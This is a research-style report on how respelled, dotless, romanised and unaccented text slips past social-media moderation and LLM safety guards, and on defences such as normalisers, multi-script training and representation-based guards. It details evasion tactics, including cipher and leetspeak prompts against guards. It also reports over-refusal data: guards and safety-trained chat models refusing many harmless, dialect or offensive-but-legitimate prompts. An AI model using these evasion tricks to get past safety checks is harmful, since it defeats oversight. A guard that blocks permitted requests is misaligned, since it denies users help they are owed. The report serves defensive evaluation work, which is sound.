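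Instagram has banned searches for several hashtags that promote eating disorders and shows a warning on others. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016), the first large quantitative study of how users responded, covers 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Users switched to misspelled versions of the restricted tags, such as the one in the paper's title, and the misspellings grew more complex over time. Communities that used the misspelled tags showed 15% to 30% higher participation in and support for this content, and the accompanying tags referred to self-harm more often.

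This is good evidence that blocking particular spellings didn't end the activity. It's weaker evidence that the ban made things worse, because the people who learn a new tag are probably the most committed. In an invented example, 1,000 people each post once under a tag, and each post gets 10 likes. After a ban, 700 of them give up and 300 move to a misspelled tag, where they each post once and get 13 likes. Likes per post have risen by 30%, but total likes have fallen by 61%, from 10,000 to 3,900.

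A later comparison suggests that moderation helps somewhat. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) examined discussions of eating disorders on Twitter/X, Reddit and TikTok, and found that platforms with weaker moderation, like Twitter/X, allowed echo chambers that amplify pro-anorexia messages. The platforms also differ in their users and in how they recommend posts, so moderation may not explain the whole difference.

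Respelled hashtags are also unusually easy to study, because they only work if strangers can find them, and so researchers can too. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes users who at first added a letter to a blocked tag, but later avoided hashtags and other textual clues. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) reports that respelled words now appear alongside coded images and sounds in short videos. Fewer respelled tags could therefore mean less of this content, or only that less of it is in writing. A text classifier that handled every misspelling would still miss a video with no incriminating text.

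### Respelled words for lawful subjects

Algospeak is the practice of respelling or replacing words to avoid automated moderation. It is most closely associated with TikTok, and much of it concerns subjects that the rules allow. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who worry that the platform will suppress videos containing words such as "lesbian" or "dead". Some write "lesbian" as "le$bean".

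News organisations also alter spellings to avoid moderation. In *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs*, an article on Journalism.co.uk, Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle explains that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Marzano's team puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words, but avoids substitute words because many viewers outside a particular language or group wouldn't understand them.

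Deutsche Welle's respellings may be less effective than code words at evading moderation. TikTok creators often find that an entirely new word works better than a respelled one. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, found the same in a laboratory test on misinformation, where language models still detected most respelled statements but far fewer of those with code words. The code words were also the hardest to decode, however, which limits their use for a broadcaster that wants a large audience.

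In *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) found that algospeak helps creators avoid penalties on harmless subjects, but often makes it harder to produce good content. The first finding comes from interviews, so it reflects what creators have noticed about their own videos. Interviews are a good way to learn why people respell words, but they can't show how common the practice is, particularly when researchers recruit people who already do it.

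Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist, calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship". In an interview with Yates of the University of Illinois news service, Calhoun argued that TikTok's moderation falls most heavily on people who are already marginalised. A TikTok spokeswoman has called users' fears misplaced, pointing out that many popular videos discuss topics close to sex. Those videos show that the platform has no blanket ban on the topic, but they don't show how many similar videos it held back.

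Teaching a filter to recognise respelled words won't correct its wrongful restrictions and could add to them. Suppose a filter wrongly restricts sex education because it penalises the word "sex", and creators switch to "seggs". If developers teach the filter that the two words mean the same thing, it will catch more pornography, but it will also restrict sex education again, because they haven't fixed the fault in how it judges the subject, which the respelling had hidden.

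People may also disguise words for other reasons, such as making sure that only certain TikTok users can understand them (*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*).

### Arabic without its dots

Fifteen of the 28 Arabic letters carry dots that distinguish them from letters of the same basic shape. Without its dots, جمعة ("Friday") becomes حمعه, which begins with a different letter of the alphabet. Early Arabic manuscripts had no dots, and readers relied on memory and context.

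*How Egyptians are using an ancient Arabic script to evade censors* (Al-Monitor, May 2021) reported that Egyptians and other Arabs had gone back to an old script without dots on Facebook and Twitter, to stop automated systems removing their posts about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Websites converted the text for them. Others moved the dots around or mixed Arabic and English letters, according to The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. Arabic speakers had used such tactics for years, but the tactics spread when users accused the platforms of taking down Palestinian posts on a large scale.

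The platforms admitted to some mistakes, which they blamed on internal bugs and algorithm errors, according to TRT World's *Workplace and algorithm bias kill Palestine content on Facebook and Twitter* (2021). The Middle East Institute describes one case in which Facebook and Instagram removed posts with the hashtag #AlAqsa, apparently because a glitch associated the mosque in Jerusalem with "dangerous organizations and individuals", and later restored them. Facebook said it deleted other Arabic posts because they went against its community standards, according to *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025).

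The #AlAqsa case gave users good reason to suspect that particular words could trigger removal, but it doesn't show that a dotless version would have stayed up. The Palestinian activists interviewed by Hasan, Nazzal and Zidani in *Beating Algorithmic Discrimination* worried about more than filters, because they also faced surveillance by the Israeli occupation, the Palestinian government, employers and relatives. Leaving out dots does little to hide a post from an employer who reads Arabic.

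Rom and Bar (2021), in *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, tested whether the trick could work in principle. They trained CAMeLBERT, an Arabic language model, on ordinary dotted text to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, and to find the names of people, places and organisations. Then they removed the dots from the test texts and tried three remedies that did not require retraining the model. The table gives F1 scores.

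| Test text | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|
| With dots | 70.55 | 81.39 |
| Without dots | 44.86 | 9.16 |
| Without dots, using a tokeniser with a dotless vocabulary | 64.50 | 72.85 |
| Without dots, using a tokeniser with both spellings | 65.03 | 71.68 |
| Dots restored by a translation model | 68.27 | 67.97 |

The main problem was that some dotless letters don't occur in modern Arabic, so the tokeniser treated words containing them as "unknown". Rom and Bar added dotless spellings to the tokeniser's vocabulary and gave each the same number as its dotted original. This simple change recovered 79% of the lost points on sentiment and 87% on names (fourth row).

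Unfamiliar characters therefore caused most of the damage, and ambiguity caused much less. Some words do become ambiguous without dots, such as those for "carpenter" and "seas", which then look the same. When Rom and Bar stripped the dots from the whole vocabulary, 5,852 of its 30,000 tokens became duplicates. In Vietnamese written without diacritics, ambiguity is the larger problem, because words like "khong" contain only ordinary letters that every tokeniser can process.

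Neither task involved detecting abuse, and the program removed every dot, whereas a person might alter only the word that seems risky. The results show that an unprepared classifier could fail badly on dotless text, but they don't show whether Facebook's did.

Al-Shaibani and Ahmad (2025), in *Dotless Arabic Text for Natural Language Processing*, found that training and testing models on dotless text gave results comparable to dotted text, with a vocabulary up to 50% smaller. Alomari, Ahmad and Al-shaibani (2026), in *Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness*, replaced the Arabic letters with 19 dotless shapes assigned at random, and models trained on the result were still competitive. The spelling therefore has to be consistent, but it doesn't have to be traditional. Spelling on social media is inconsistent because some users drop every dot while others drop a few or put them in the wrong place,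 and a classifier has to handle ordinary Arabic as well.

A general chat model may recover much of the missing information without special training. In *A Tale of Two Scripts* (2025), GPT-4o corrected a rough conversion of Judeo-Arabic (Arabic written in Hebrew letters) into Arabic script. Its accuracy was 90.4% when the Hebrew text included dots on the letters and 86.4% when it didn't.

The small drop is a little misleading, because only 16.6% of the words contained dots. On those words, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 72.1% when the dots were removed, and on words with several dotted letters it was only 31.5% without them. Dots are much more common in Arabic script, so removing them could reduce accuracy more there. But GPT-4o was presumably trained on far more ordinary Arabic than Judeo-Arabic, which should make it better at predicting the missing dots.

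People were still leaving the dots off Arabic letters three years later. Users in North Africa described the practice to Elswah (2024) for *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, and their examples included a greeting for a blessed Friday. A language researcher who had worked at a technology company told Elswah that such tricks may work for a while, but users have to keep inventing new ones because platforms regularly retrain their models. Dotless Arabic may have persisted because the platforms hadn't caught up or, just as plausibly, because users believed it worked and had no way to check.

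Missing dots can also be accidental. Rom and Bar wrote that digital text strictly uses dots, but *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, lists a missing dot among the misspellings that users commonly type, along with words run together and dialect mixed into standard Arabic. The model's training included 5,131 examples in which the answer recovers the intended question from a misspelled prompt. A platform that treated missing dots as a sign of evasion would sometimes penalise people for typing mistakes.

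### Dialects, Latin letters and mixed languages

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, has produced the most direct evidence on how platforms moderate informal writing. For its 2024 report, Elswah interviewed six moderators, six current or former employees of Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, and two digital rights advocates. Elswah also ran focus groups and surveyed 111 users in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. People there write their dialects in Arabic script or Arabizi, and often mix Arabic with another language in one sentence.

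A researcher at a social media company told Elswah that models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic perform worse than those trained on Modern Standard Arabic, because there is less data. Elswah also found that the available datasets contain too few examples of Arabizi and code-switching.

Passing an uncertain case to a human moderator doesn't always help, because moderators received posts from any Arab country and a word's meaning can vary by country. "Qar'a", for instance, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. One moderator attributed most of the errors to a poor grasp of the language. Another, at TikTok, reviewed about 170 videos a day and had 20 seconds to a minute for each, which leaves little time to work out an unfamiliar spelling.

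Some moderation errors have nothing to do with informal writing. North African creators noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"), a phrase people use in prayer and to express joy. The filter recognised the words but apparently treated them as a sign of terrorism.

In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared these findings with case studies of three other languages. The table summarises what they report about informal writing and automated moderation.

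| Language | How people write it | Difficulty for automated moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Arabizi, code-switching | Few examples in training data |
| Tamil | Latin letters, often mixed with English | Much of the training data is formal text |
| Kiswahili | Sheng (a youth variety), code-switching | Vocabulary changes quickly, little data |
| Quechua | Several regional varieties | Little data, and some companies translate posts into Spanish for review |

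This evidence comes from interviews, focus groups, surveys and discussions with language researchers, so it gives reasons to expect errors but doesn't measure how many occur. The controlled tests on Bangla do measure errors on romanised text, but they use models that platforms may not run. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that platforms moderate romanised Tamil and Arabizi worse than text in the native scripts, though neither gives an error rate for any platform.

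Platforms told CDT that automated tools for such languages are difficult and expensive to build because training data and research are scarce. This reasonably explains some of the gap in moderation between languages, but local researchers have collected data and built tools for these languages, and many feel ignored by the companies. Detecting well-known slurs should also not require much new research, yet Tamil-speaking users who belong to oppressed castes or are LGBTQ+ said that such slurs against them stayed up, while platforms swiftly removed words with similar connotations in other languages.

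Written rules can also lead moderators to miss harmful posts. Former Quechua moderators worked from policies drafted in Spanish and left some harmful posts up because the terms had no Spanish equivalent and so broke no clear rule. Some users post in Quechua instead of Spanish because they have found that the platform often leaves it unmoderated, so they don't need to disguise their spelling.

The 2025 report also shows how easily observers can mistake ordinary writing for evasion. It lists writing Tamil in Latin letters and mixing it with English among "tactics of resistance", even though it describes people as doing this "for ease and convenience". A platform that took the list literally might treat romanised Tamil as suspicious and penalise people for the way they normally type, as Llama Guard 3 in effect did when it flagged a fifth of the safe romanised Bangla prompts.

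None of these observations concerns Vietnamese, so they can't show whether people who drop Vietnamese diacritics have more posts removed, or whether people respell sensitive Vietnamese words to keep posts up.

### What users can infer about filters

In Elswah's survey, 41% of 110 respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The most common explanation, chosen by 25 people, was politics. Only eight thought they had broken the rules, and seven thought the platform didn't understand their language. The chart gives the number of people answering as 82, but the report describes the 25 as a majority, which would be true only if the total were the 45 people (41% of 110) who reported a removal or restriction. The respondents were a small, mostly female, non-random sample, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the region. Their explanations are also guesses,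 because the platform often didn't give a reason for its decision.

A fall in views is even harder to interpret than a removal. One Moroccan creator told Elswah that about 20,000 people usually watch their Instagram stories, but barely 1,000 do when they mention Palestine. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance if it happens repeatedly, but it could have several causes. A former Meta employee explained that the company can reduce the visibility of a whole topic or of an account that often breaks the rules. Meta had also announced that it would stop proactively recommending political content on Instagram. Some users replace the word "Palestine" with a watermelon emoji, which might get past a word filter but would not restore the visibility of a restricted account.

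Trial and error can also convince creators that disguising words works when it has no effect. Suppose a creator reposts a video that got few views, disguising more words each time, and each upload has a 20% chance of doing well whatever its spelling. The chance that at least one of ten uploads does well is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the creator stops at the first success, the latest disguise will seem to have worked.

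Researchers could test such beliefs by having many comparable accounts post the same harmless text, with a randomly chosen half using an altered spelling, and then comparing removals and views. This would measure false alarms and could show, for example, whether Instagram hides a harmless comment more often in Arabizi than in Arabic script. Measuring missed abuse this way would require posting abuse, which is much harder to justify.

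An abusive post that stays up is also poor evidence about a classifier. The classifier may have misread it or scored it just under the threshold, or a moderator may have approved it or not reached it yet. The platform may also have hidden the post from nearly everyone while still showing it to its author as normal. Hartmann and colleagues avoided this problem by sending text directly to commercial moderation services, but outsiders generally can't do that with a platform's internal systems.

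Platforms could answer many of these questions from their own records. EFF, a digital rights group, criticises them for refusing to disclose how their recommendation systems work. The platforms say spammers would exploit the information, but EFF compares this to relying on secrecy for computer security, which experts consider foolish. The platforms' argument has some merit for spelling, since a list of the respellings that a filter misses would help people evade it, but it is much weaker against publishing a single error rate for Arabizi and another for Arabic script.

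The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Arabic, Tamil and Vietnamese are not official EU languages, and the law doesn't require separate figures for different ways of writing a language.

Measuring the miss rate separately for Arabizi would take some work. If one Arabizi comment in 100 is abusive, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten abusive comments, and one extra miss will change the measured miss rate by about ten percentage points. People who know the dialect would have to read about 20,000 comments to find 200 abusive ones. Sampling only comments that users had reported would require less reading, but it would leave out abuse that nobody reported.

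## Trials of defences and their cost to ordinary users

A developer whose classifier does badly on informal writing can correct the slang, restore missing accents, train the classifier on every written form, or give it several versions of each message. Researchers have tried all four, but on different data, so readers can't rank the defences by comparing their scores directly.

### Correcting slang spellings

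A lexical normaliser replaces non-standard words with standard ones, such as "ko" with "không", before the classifier receives the comment. Researchers often score normalisers by error reduction rate, which is the number of words corrected minus the number spoiled, divided by the number that needed correcting. The best system in the *ViLexNorm* paper reached 57.74%. Sentences in that corpus average nearly two non-standard words, so about 0.8 errors per sentence remain, counting both words the system failed to correct and words it spoiled.

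ViSoLex, a 2025 tool described in *VietNormalizer* (2026), handles phonetic misspellings and code-switching as well as teencode. The benchmark *MultiLexNorm++* (2026) includes Vietnamese social media comments from 2023, annotated by native speakers aged 20 to 22. A tool that scores well on those comments may still fail on slang that has appeared since 2023.

Even a perfect normaliser might not help moderation much. When Ha and colleagues added mild teencode to the ViHSD hate speech comments, JEV lost 2.39 points, so undoing those changes could recover at most that much. In the earlier ViSoBERT experiments, correcting real teencode raised scores by less than half a point.

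Telling a chat model to ignore misspellings and slang may be worse than doing nothing. In *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of offensive Danish, this instruction lowered performance in six of eight cases, once by 45.8%. Eight coin tosses give six or more heads about one time in seven, so the count alone is weak evidence of harm. The paper attributes the declines to the instruction distracting models that already cope with such text. Slang can also be part of what makes a comment offensive, so ignoring it can discard useful evidence.

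### Restoring Vietnamese diacritics

Missing diacritics lowered JEV's score on ViHSD by 16.07 points, so restoring them could help much more. According to *On the Use of Machine Translation-Based Approaches for Vietnamese Diacritic Restoration*, a dictionary tool restored diacritics with 60% to 85% accuracy, depending on the subject, and statistical methods mostly reached about 94% or 95%. That paper's own system, described earlier, reached 97.32% on news articles.

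These figures depend on what counts as an error. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Diacritic Restoration in Romanian Texts* (2025) measures accuracy both by character and by word, which can differ greatly. Suppose a parent types "Con toi ngu roi" for "Con tôi ngủ rồi" ("my child is asleep"), and a program restores it as "Con tôi ngu rồi" ("my child has become stupid"). The program got 11 of 12 letters right but only three of four words, and it turned a harmless remark into an insult.

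Some apparent errors in diacritics restoration are not errors. *Diacritics Restoration using BERT with Analysis on Czech language* (Náplava, Straka and Straková, 2021) reports a manual check of every apparent error its system made in Czech. About 19% were plausible alternatives, and 25% corrected faulty source text. A plausible alternative can still change a safety decision, because "asleep" and "stupid" are both plausible in the example above.

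The effect on abuse detection depends on how often the program restores the insulting words correctly. If it does so with probability r, the share of abuse caught is

r × C + (1 − r) × W,

where C is the share caught when the insult is right and W the share caught when it is wrong. Take the invented classifier from the start of this report, which caught 80% of abuse in standard spelling and 40% without diacritics. Suppose it catches only 10% when the program has replaced the insult with a harmless word.

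| Insulting words restored correctly | Abuse caught |
|---|---|
| 97% | 78% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 43% | 40% |
| 30% | 31% |

If the program restored fewer than 43% of insults correctly, this platform would catch more abuse by leaving the diacritics off. A program with 97% accuracy overall could still fall below that threshold. For example, "ngủ" (sleep) is more common in newspapers than "ngu" (stupid), so a program trained on news may turn "ngu" into "ngủ" even when the writer meant the insult. Developers therefore need to measure restoration accuracy on abusive comments separately and count how many harmless words turn into insults.

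There appears to be no published trial of a Vietnamese hate speech classifier on comments with restored diacritics. The nearest evidence is Rom and Bar's experiment on Arabic without dots, where a translation model that restored the dots recovered 91% of the points lost on sentiment and 81% of those lost on names. Restoration could recover less in Vietnamese, because more of the loss there comes from ambiguity.

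A restoration program can also damage correct text. It might turn the English word "me" in a code-switched comment into "mẹ" ("mother"). Running the program only on comments that seem to need it would limit the damage.

### Training on every written form

Kabir and colleagues tested the third defence on Bangla. They trained four versions of a classifier based on MuRIL, a small language model for Indian languages. Three versions learned from one written form each, and the fourth, BanglaShield, learned from all three forms. The table gives macro-F1 on each form of the same 2,049 test prompts.

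| Training text | Bangla script | Code-switched | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-switched | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Adding the other two forms raised the score on romanised prompts by 45 points compared with training on Bangla script alone, without lowering the score on Bangla script. MuRIL's developers had already trained it on transliterated text, but the classifier evidently still needed safety examples in that form. BanglaShield also received three times as many training examples as the other versions, although they came from the same 7,172 prompts, and the researchers trained it only once. Neither could plausibly explain a 45-point gain, but the 0.6-point gain on Bangla script may be chance.

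BanglaShield will probably do worse on romanised Bangla written by people. The same translation model romanised both the training and the test prompts, so BanglaShield was tested on the spelling habits it had learned. In one example, the translation model wrote the word for "how" as "kibhabe", while another Bangla benchmark has "kivabe". People use both spellings, and a classifier that has learned one may not recognise the other.

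The training and test prompts also come from the same six sources and were labelled using the same rules. This helps explain why BanglaShield beat the best chat model by more than 42 points on every form, since the chat models received only the names of the four labels. A fairer test would use prompts from a source that was not used to train BanglaShield.

BanglaShield missed at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts, whichever form they were written in. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but the other scores imply that BanglaShield wrongly flagged about 17 of the 698 safe prompts in Bangla script and about 23 when romanised, or 2% to 3%. However, 576 of the safe prompts are customer requests built from a handful of templates that also appear in the training data, and BanglaShield got all of those right. It flagged about 14% of the other 122 in Bangla script and 19% when romanised, which is probably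 closer to what people with varied questions would experience.

This defence is easier to apply in Vietnamese, and the test problem is smaller. A program that removes every diacritic, including the stroke on đ, produces almost exactly what people type when they omit all diacritics. A developer can therefore add an unaccented copy of each training comment with very little work. ViSoBERT was apparently trained on unaccented comments and showed only a small loss, which suggests that this would work. Realistic slang is harder to generate, so developers would still need real examples of it.

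Developers could instead convert romanised Bangla back to Bangla script before classifying it. A classifier trained on Bangla script scores 87.2 on that script, so this approach would match BanglaShield's 84.4 on romanised prompts if conversion lowered the score by less than about three points. Nobody has published that comparison. Developers may be able to use both methods, because *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) found that adding informal text to training and cleaning up the input fix different kinds of failure. That study tested whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, so it supports trying both on a safety task but doesn't show that the combination works there.

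### What filters block

A classifier's score doesn't show how much harm it prevents when it filters prompts for a chat model. Kabir and colleagues estimated this for existing classifiers by combining their decisions with chat models' recorded answers. The table shows the average percentage of harmful and severe prompts that six chat models complied with. It also shows the percentage of merely offensive prompts that each classifier blocked, although these prompts should get a useful answer.

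| Filter | Complied, Bangla script | Complied, romanised | Offensive blocked, Bangla script | Offensive blocked, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 34.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The chat model's own label | 30.2 | 29.1 | 26.2 | 14.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.5 | 19.3 | 26.8 | 30.3 |
| PolyGuard | 19.6 | 22.5 | 62.1 | 28.7 |
| IndicGuard | 16.5 | 22.6 | 63.1 | 29.6 |

Asking a chat model to label a prompt before answering it lowered its compliance rate by only about five points. The two filters that were strongest on Bangla script blocked more than 60% of the offensive prompts, so a user who swore at the chatbot would usually get no answer. This is partly because these filters label prompts only "safe" or "unsafe". BanglaShield has a separate label for offensive prompts, so a developer could let them through, but the researchers didn't test BanglaShield as a filter.

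### Several views of one prompt

*BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026) keeps the user's text and gives the classifier other versions alongside it. One version has cleaned-up Unicode and punctuation. Others add Bangla-script hints for common romanised words, mark which parts are in which script, and standardise common misspellings. If the classifier doesn't recognise a word in one version, it may recognise it in another, and a bad correction doesn't erase the original.

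A simple statistical model then counts short sequences of characters and words across all the versions. It estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe, safe or "safe-sensitive" (a harmless question on a delicate subject). The guard refuses the prompt if the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to "review" if none of the three probabilities is above 0.55. In the trial, no person reviewed these prompts. The user received a fixed refusal or a request for clarification, and the chat model never received the prompt.

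The guard caught 88.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 55.2% for Qwen3Guard, and wrongly flagged 20.0% of harmless ones, compared with 13.3%. But the guard had an advantage because it was trained on prompts from the same collection. Hassan and Hossain also didn't test a version without the extra views, so it's unclear whether the views or the Bangla training data explain the higher detection rate. The model is also given the written form of each prompt, which a real system would have to identify.

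With the guard in place, the four chat models tested refused between 39.3% and 44.4% of harmless prompts, about twice the guard's own 20.0%. The review rule appears to account for the difference. The paper gives the size of the test as 354 prompts, but the percentages for the guards fit 186 prompts, 96 unsafe and 90 harmless. (For instance, 88.5% is 85 out of 96, and no whole number out of the stated 204 unsafe prompts gives it.) TituLLM, one of the chat models, never refused anything without the guard, so its guarded results reveal what the guard did:

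| Guard's decision | Unsafe prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 85 | 18 |
| Review | 5 | 20 |
| Allow | 6 | 52 |

The review rule stopped five more unsafe prompts and 20 more harmless ones. It may have stopped some of the harmless ones because it checks each label's probability separately. For example, if the model gives a prompt a 50% chance of being safe, 42% of being safe-sensitive and 8% of being unsafe, the prompt has a 92% chance of being harmless, but the guard blocks it because no single label passes 55%. A rule that added the probabilities of the two harmless labels would avoid this.

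### Dialect and misspelled prompts

The highest over-refusal rate in the trial was 73.3%, on harmless prompts in regional dialects. Three of the four guarded models had this rate, but they shared one guard and apparently the same 15 prompts, so they count as a single result of 11 refusals out of 15. With so few prompts, the true rate could be from about 48% to 89%. The fourth model, TigerLLM, was tested on more prompts and refused 60.7% of harmless dialect prompts, compared with 33.3% in standard Bangla.

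A gap that size is unlikely to be chance, but dialect may not be the whole cause. The dialect prompts come from a hate speech dataset and aren't translations of the standard prompts, so even the harmless ones may cover more heated subjects. Hassan and Hossain suggest that the guard treats dialect as a sign of uncertainty, which fits how the review rule works. Having speakers of a dialect rewrite the standard prompts would show how much of the gap is due to dialect rather than subject matter.

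The evidence on misspelled Bangla is weaker. TigerLLM with the guard refused 43.3% of harmless prompts when they were misspelled, 33.3% when they were in standard Bangla and 26.7% when they were romanised, but these differences amount to a few prompts out of 30. The refusals in standard Bangla are a clearer problem, because they would affect people who write formally too.

### Why the result for Claude is unreliable

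In the same trial, Claude Opus 4.8 without the guard had an attack success rate of 93.8%. This rate reflects the scoring method more than how often the model refused unsafe prompts in Bangla. For each unsafe prompt, a program searched the answer for typical refusal phrases and counted the attack as successful if it found none. Careful partial answers and refusals in unexpected words therefore counted as successes. The researchers also cut Claude's answers at 128 tokens, and many reached the limit, so some refusals may have come after the cut.

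Some of the "unsafe" prompts also seem harmless. One asks what security measures the chatbot has against attempts to extract its instructions, and a polite answer would count as a successful attack.

The result is hard to reconcile with Kabir and colleagues' test, in which the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 replied inappropriately to about 9% of harmful and severe prompts in Bangla script. The two studies used different prompts, though they share some sources.

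The guard lowered Claude's rate from 93.8% to 6.3%, but this comparison has the same flaw. The guard refuses in fixed wording that the scoring program recognises, while Claude words its refusals in its own way. The 6.3% is a reasonable measure of how many unsafe prompts got past the guard, but the drop doesn't show how much harm the guard prevented.

### Safety training from templates

Developers can also train the chat model itself to refuse harmful requests in more languages. Translation models often refuse to translate the harmful prompts needed for this training. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced the harmful words in each prompt with labelled gaps, translated the remaining template, and filled the gaps in the target language. They also filled the gaps with harmless words to create matching prompts that the chat model should answer.

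The table compares four chat models before and after two steps of training on 44 languages, first on example answers and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. Attack success and over-refusal are averages over 60 languages, and the last two columns show the percentage of school maths problems answered correctly.

| Model | Attack success, before | After | Over-refusal, before | After | Maths, before | After |
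|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 6.3 | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 6.0 | 80.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 19.8 | 83.0 | 76.2 |

Attack success fell for every model, but the side effects varied. Olmo refused seven times as many harmless prompts as before, and all four models got worse at maths. Llama's over-refusal hardly changed on the matched prompts but rose from 4.6% to 24.8% on OR-Bench, a separate English test. Some of those refusals may be correct. The researchers judged about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts to be harmful, and human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked in the researchers' own data.

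The reported tests don't cover missing accents, teencode or romanised text. Neuwinger and colleagues required prompts to be fluent and natural, and their tests varied the language, local references and phrasing. The training languages include Vietnamese and Swiss German. Swiss German has no standard spelling, but a single model wrote the Swiss German text and may have spelled it more consistently than people do.

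The training helped almost as much in languages it didn't include, so some of the benefit might carry over to informal spelling. The Bangla experiment gives reason to doubt this, because training in one script helped very little in another. Removing the diacritics from the Vietnamese prompts would be an easy way to test it.

### Guards that read a model's internal representations

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, use the chat model's own processing of a prompt to decide whether it is harmful. They look for a layer where a sentence and its translation have similar representations, then train a small classifier on that layer. To choose the layer, they calculate

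U = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs.

A high U means the layer represents meaning more than language, so a classifier trained at that layer on some languages should work on others. The classifier also adds very little delay, because the chat model has to process the prompt anyway.

The table gives average accuracy in detecting harmful prompts. "Ciphers" are English prompts in 20 artificial codes, such as shifted alphabets.

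| Guard | Well-resourced languages | Poorly resourced languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3 | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| PolyGuard | 94.5 | 79.2 | 21.3 |
| AegisGuard (defensive) | 88.1 | 76.3 | 83.2 |

OmniGuard's advantage is clearest in low-resource languages, but AegisGuard did better on the ciphers. Several of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, so the averages don't measure how often either guard would block a harmless message in an unfamiliar spelling.

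Verma and colleagues didn't test romanised, code-switched or unaccented text. Vietnamese was one of the training languages, but the prompts came from Google Translate, which normally writes diacritics. Leetspeak is the closest of the 20 ciphers to informal spelling, but the averages combine it with codes that nobody uses in conversation.

A developer could get an early indication by calculating U for ordinary Vietnamese sentences with and without diacritics, which needs no harmful prompts. A low U would suggest that the guard may not transfer. A high U would be encouraging but not proof that it does, since "asleep" and "stupid" could still end up with the same representation. The method also needs access to the model's internal state and depends on the model understanding the text. In the earlier self-decoding experiments, models didn't always use the meaning of a respelled request even when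 they could recover it.

### A test that a deployer could run

None of these trials measured both missed harm and over-refusal on informal text that people wrote themselves. A company that runs a chatbot or moderates comments could measure both as follows.

1. Read a random sample of real messages and count how many are in each written form. Include combinations, such as teencode without diacritics.

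2. Collect about 400 harmful and 400 harmless messages. The harmless ones should include rude remarks, delicate questions and words that resemble insults once their diacritics are gone. Polite customer requests alone make the test too easy.

3. Ask several native speakers to rewrite each message as they would type it to a friend, in every form that is common among users. Programs can remove diacritics reliably, but people should write the slang, dialect and romanised versions.

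4. Show each informal version to other speakers who haven't read the original, and have them label it. If they can't tell whether "ngu" means "asleep" or "stupid", report that message separately instead of counting it as the classifier's error.

5. Set the thresholds on different messages, then run the whole system with and without the defence. Record the decisions of the classifier and the chat model separately. Let answers finish, and have people check a sample for refusals, real help and confused replies.

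6. For each written form, report the share of harmful messages that got through and the share of harmless messages that the system blocked or refused. Then count the messages whose result changed with the spelling. Suppose that, out of 400 harmful messages, the classifier misses 20 only without diacritics and 5 only with them. The miss rate is then 3.75 points higher without diacritics, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 6.2 points. With 15 messages, even a large difference could be chance.

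7. Convert the rates into numbers of messages. Suppose users send 3,000 unaccented messages a day, of which 30 are harmful. A defence that cuts the miss rate from 40% to 10% stops nine more harmful messages a day. If it also raises over-refusal from 2% to 10%, it blocks about 238 more harmless ones, or 26 for each extra harmful message it stops. That may be acceptable if the harm is severe, or if "blocking" only means that a person checks the message first. It would be hard to justify for mild insults.

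8. Repeat the test with newly collected messages when the classifier or the slang changes.
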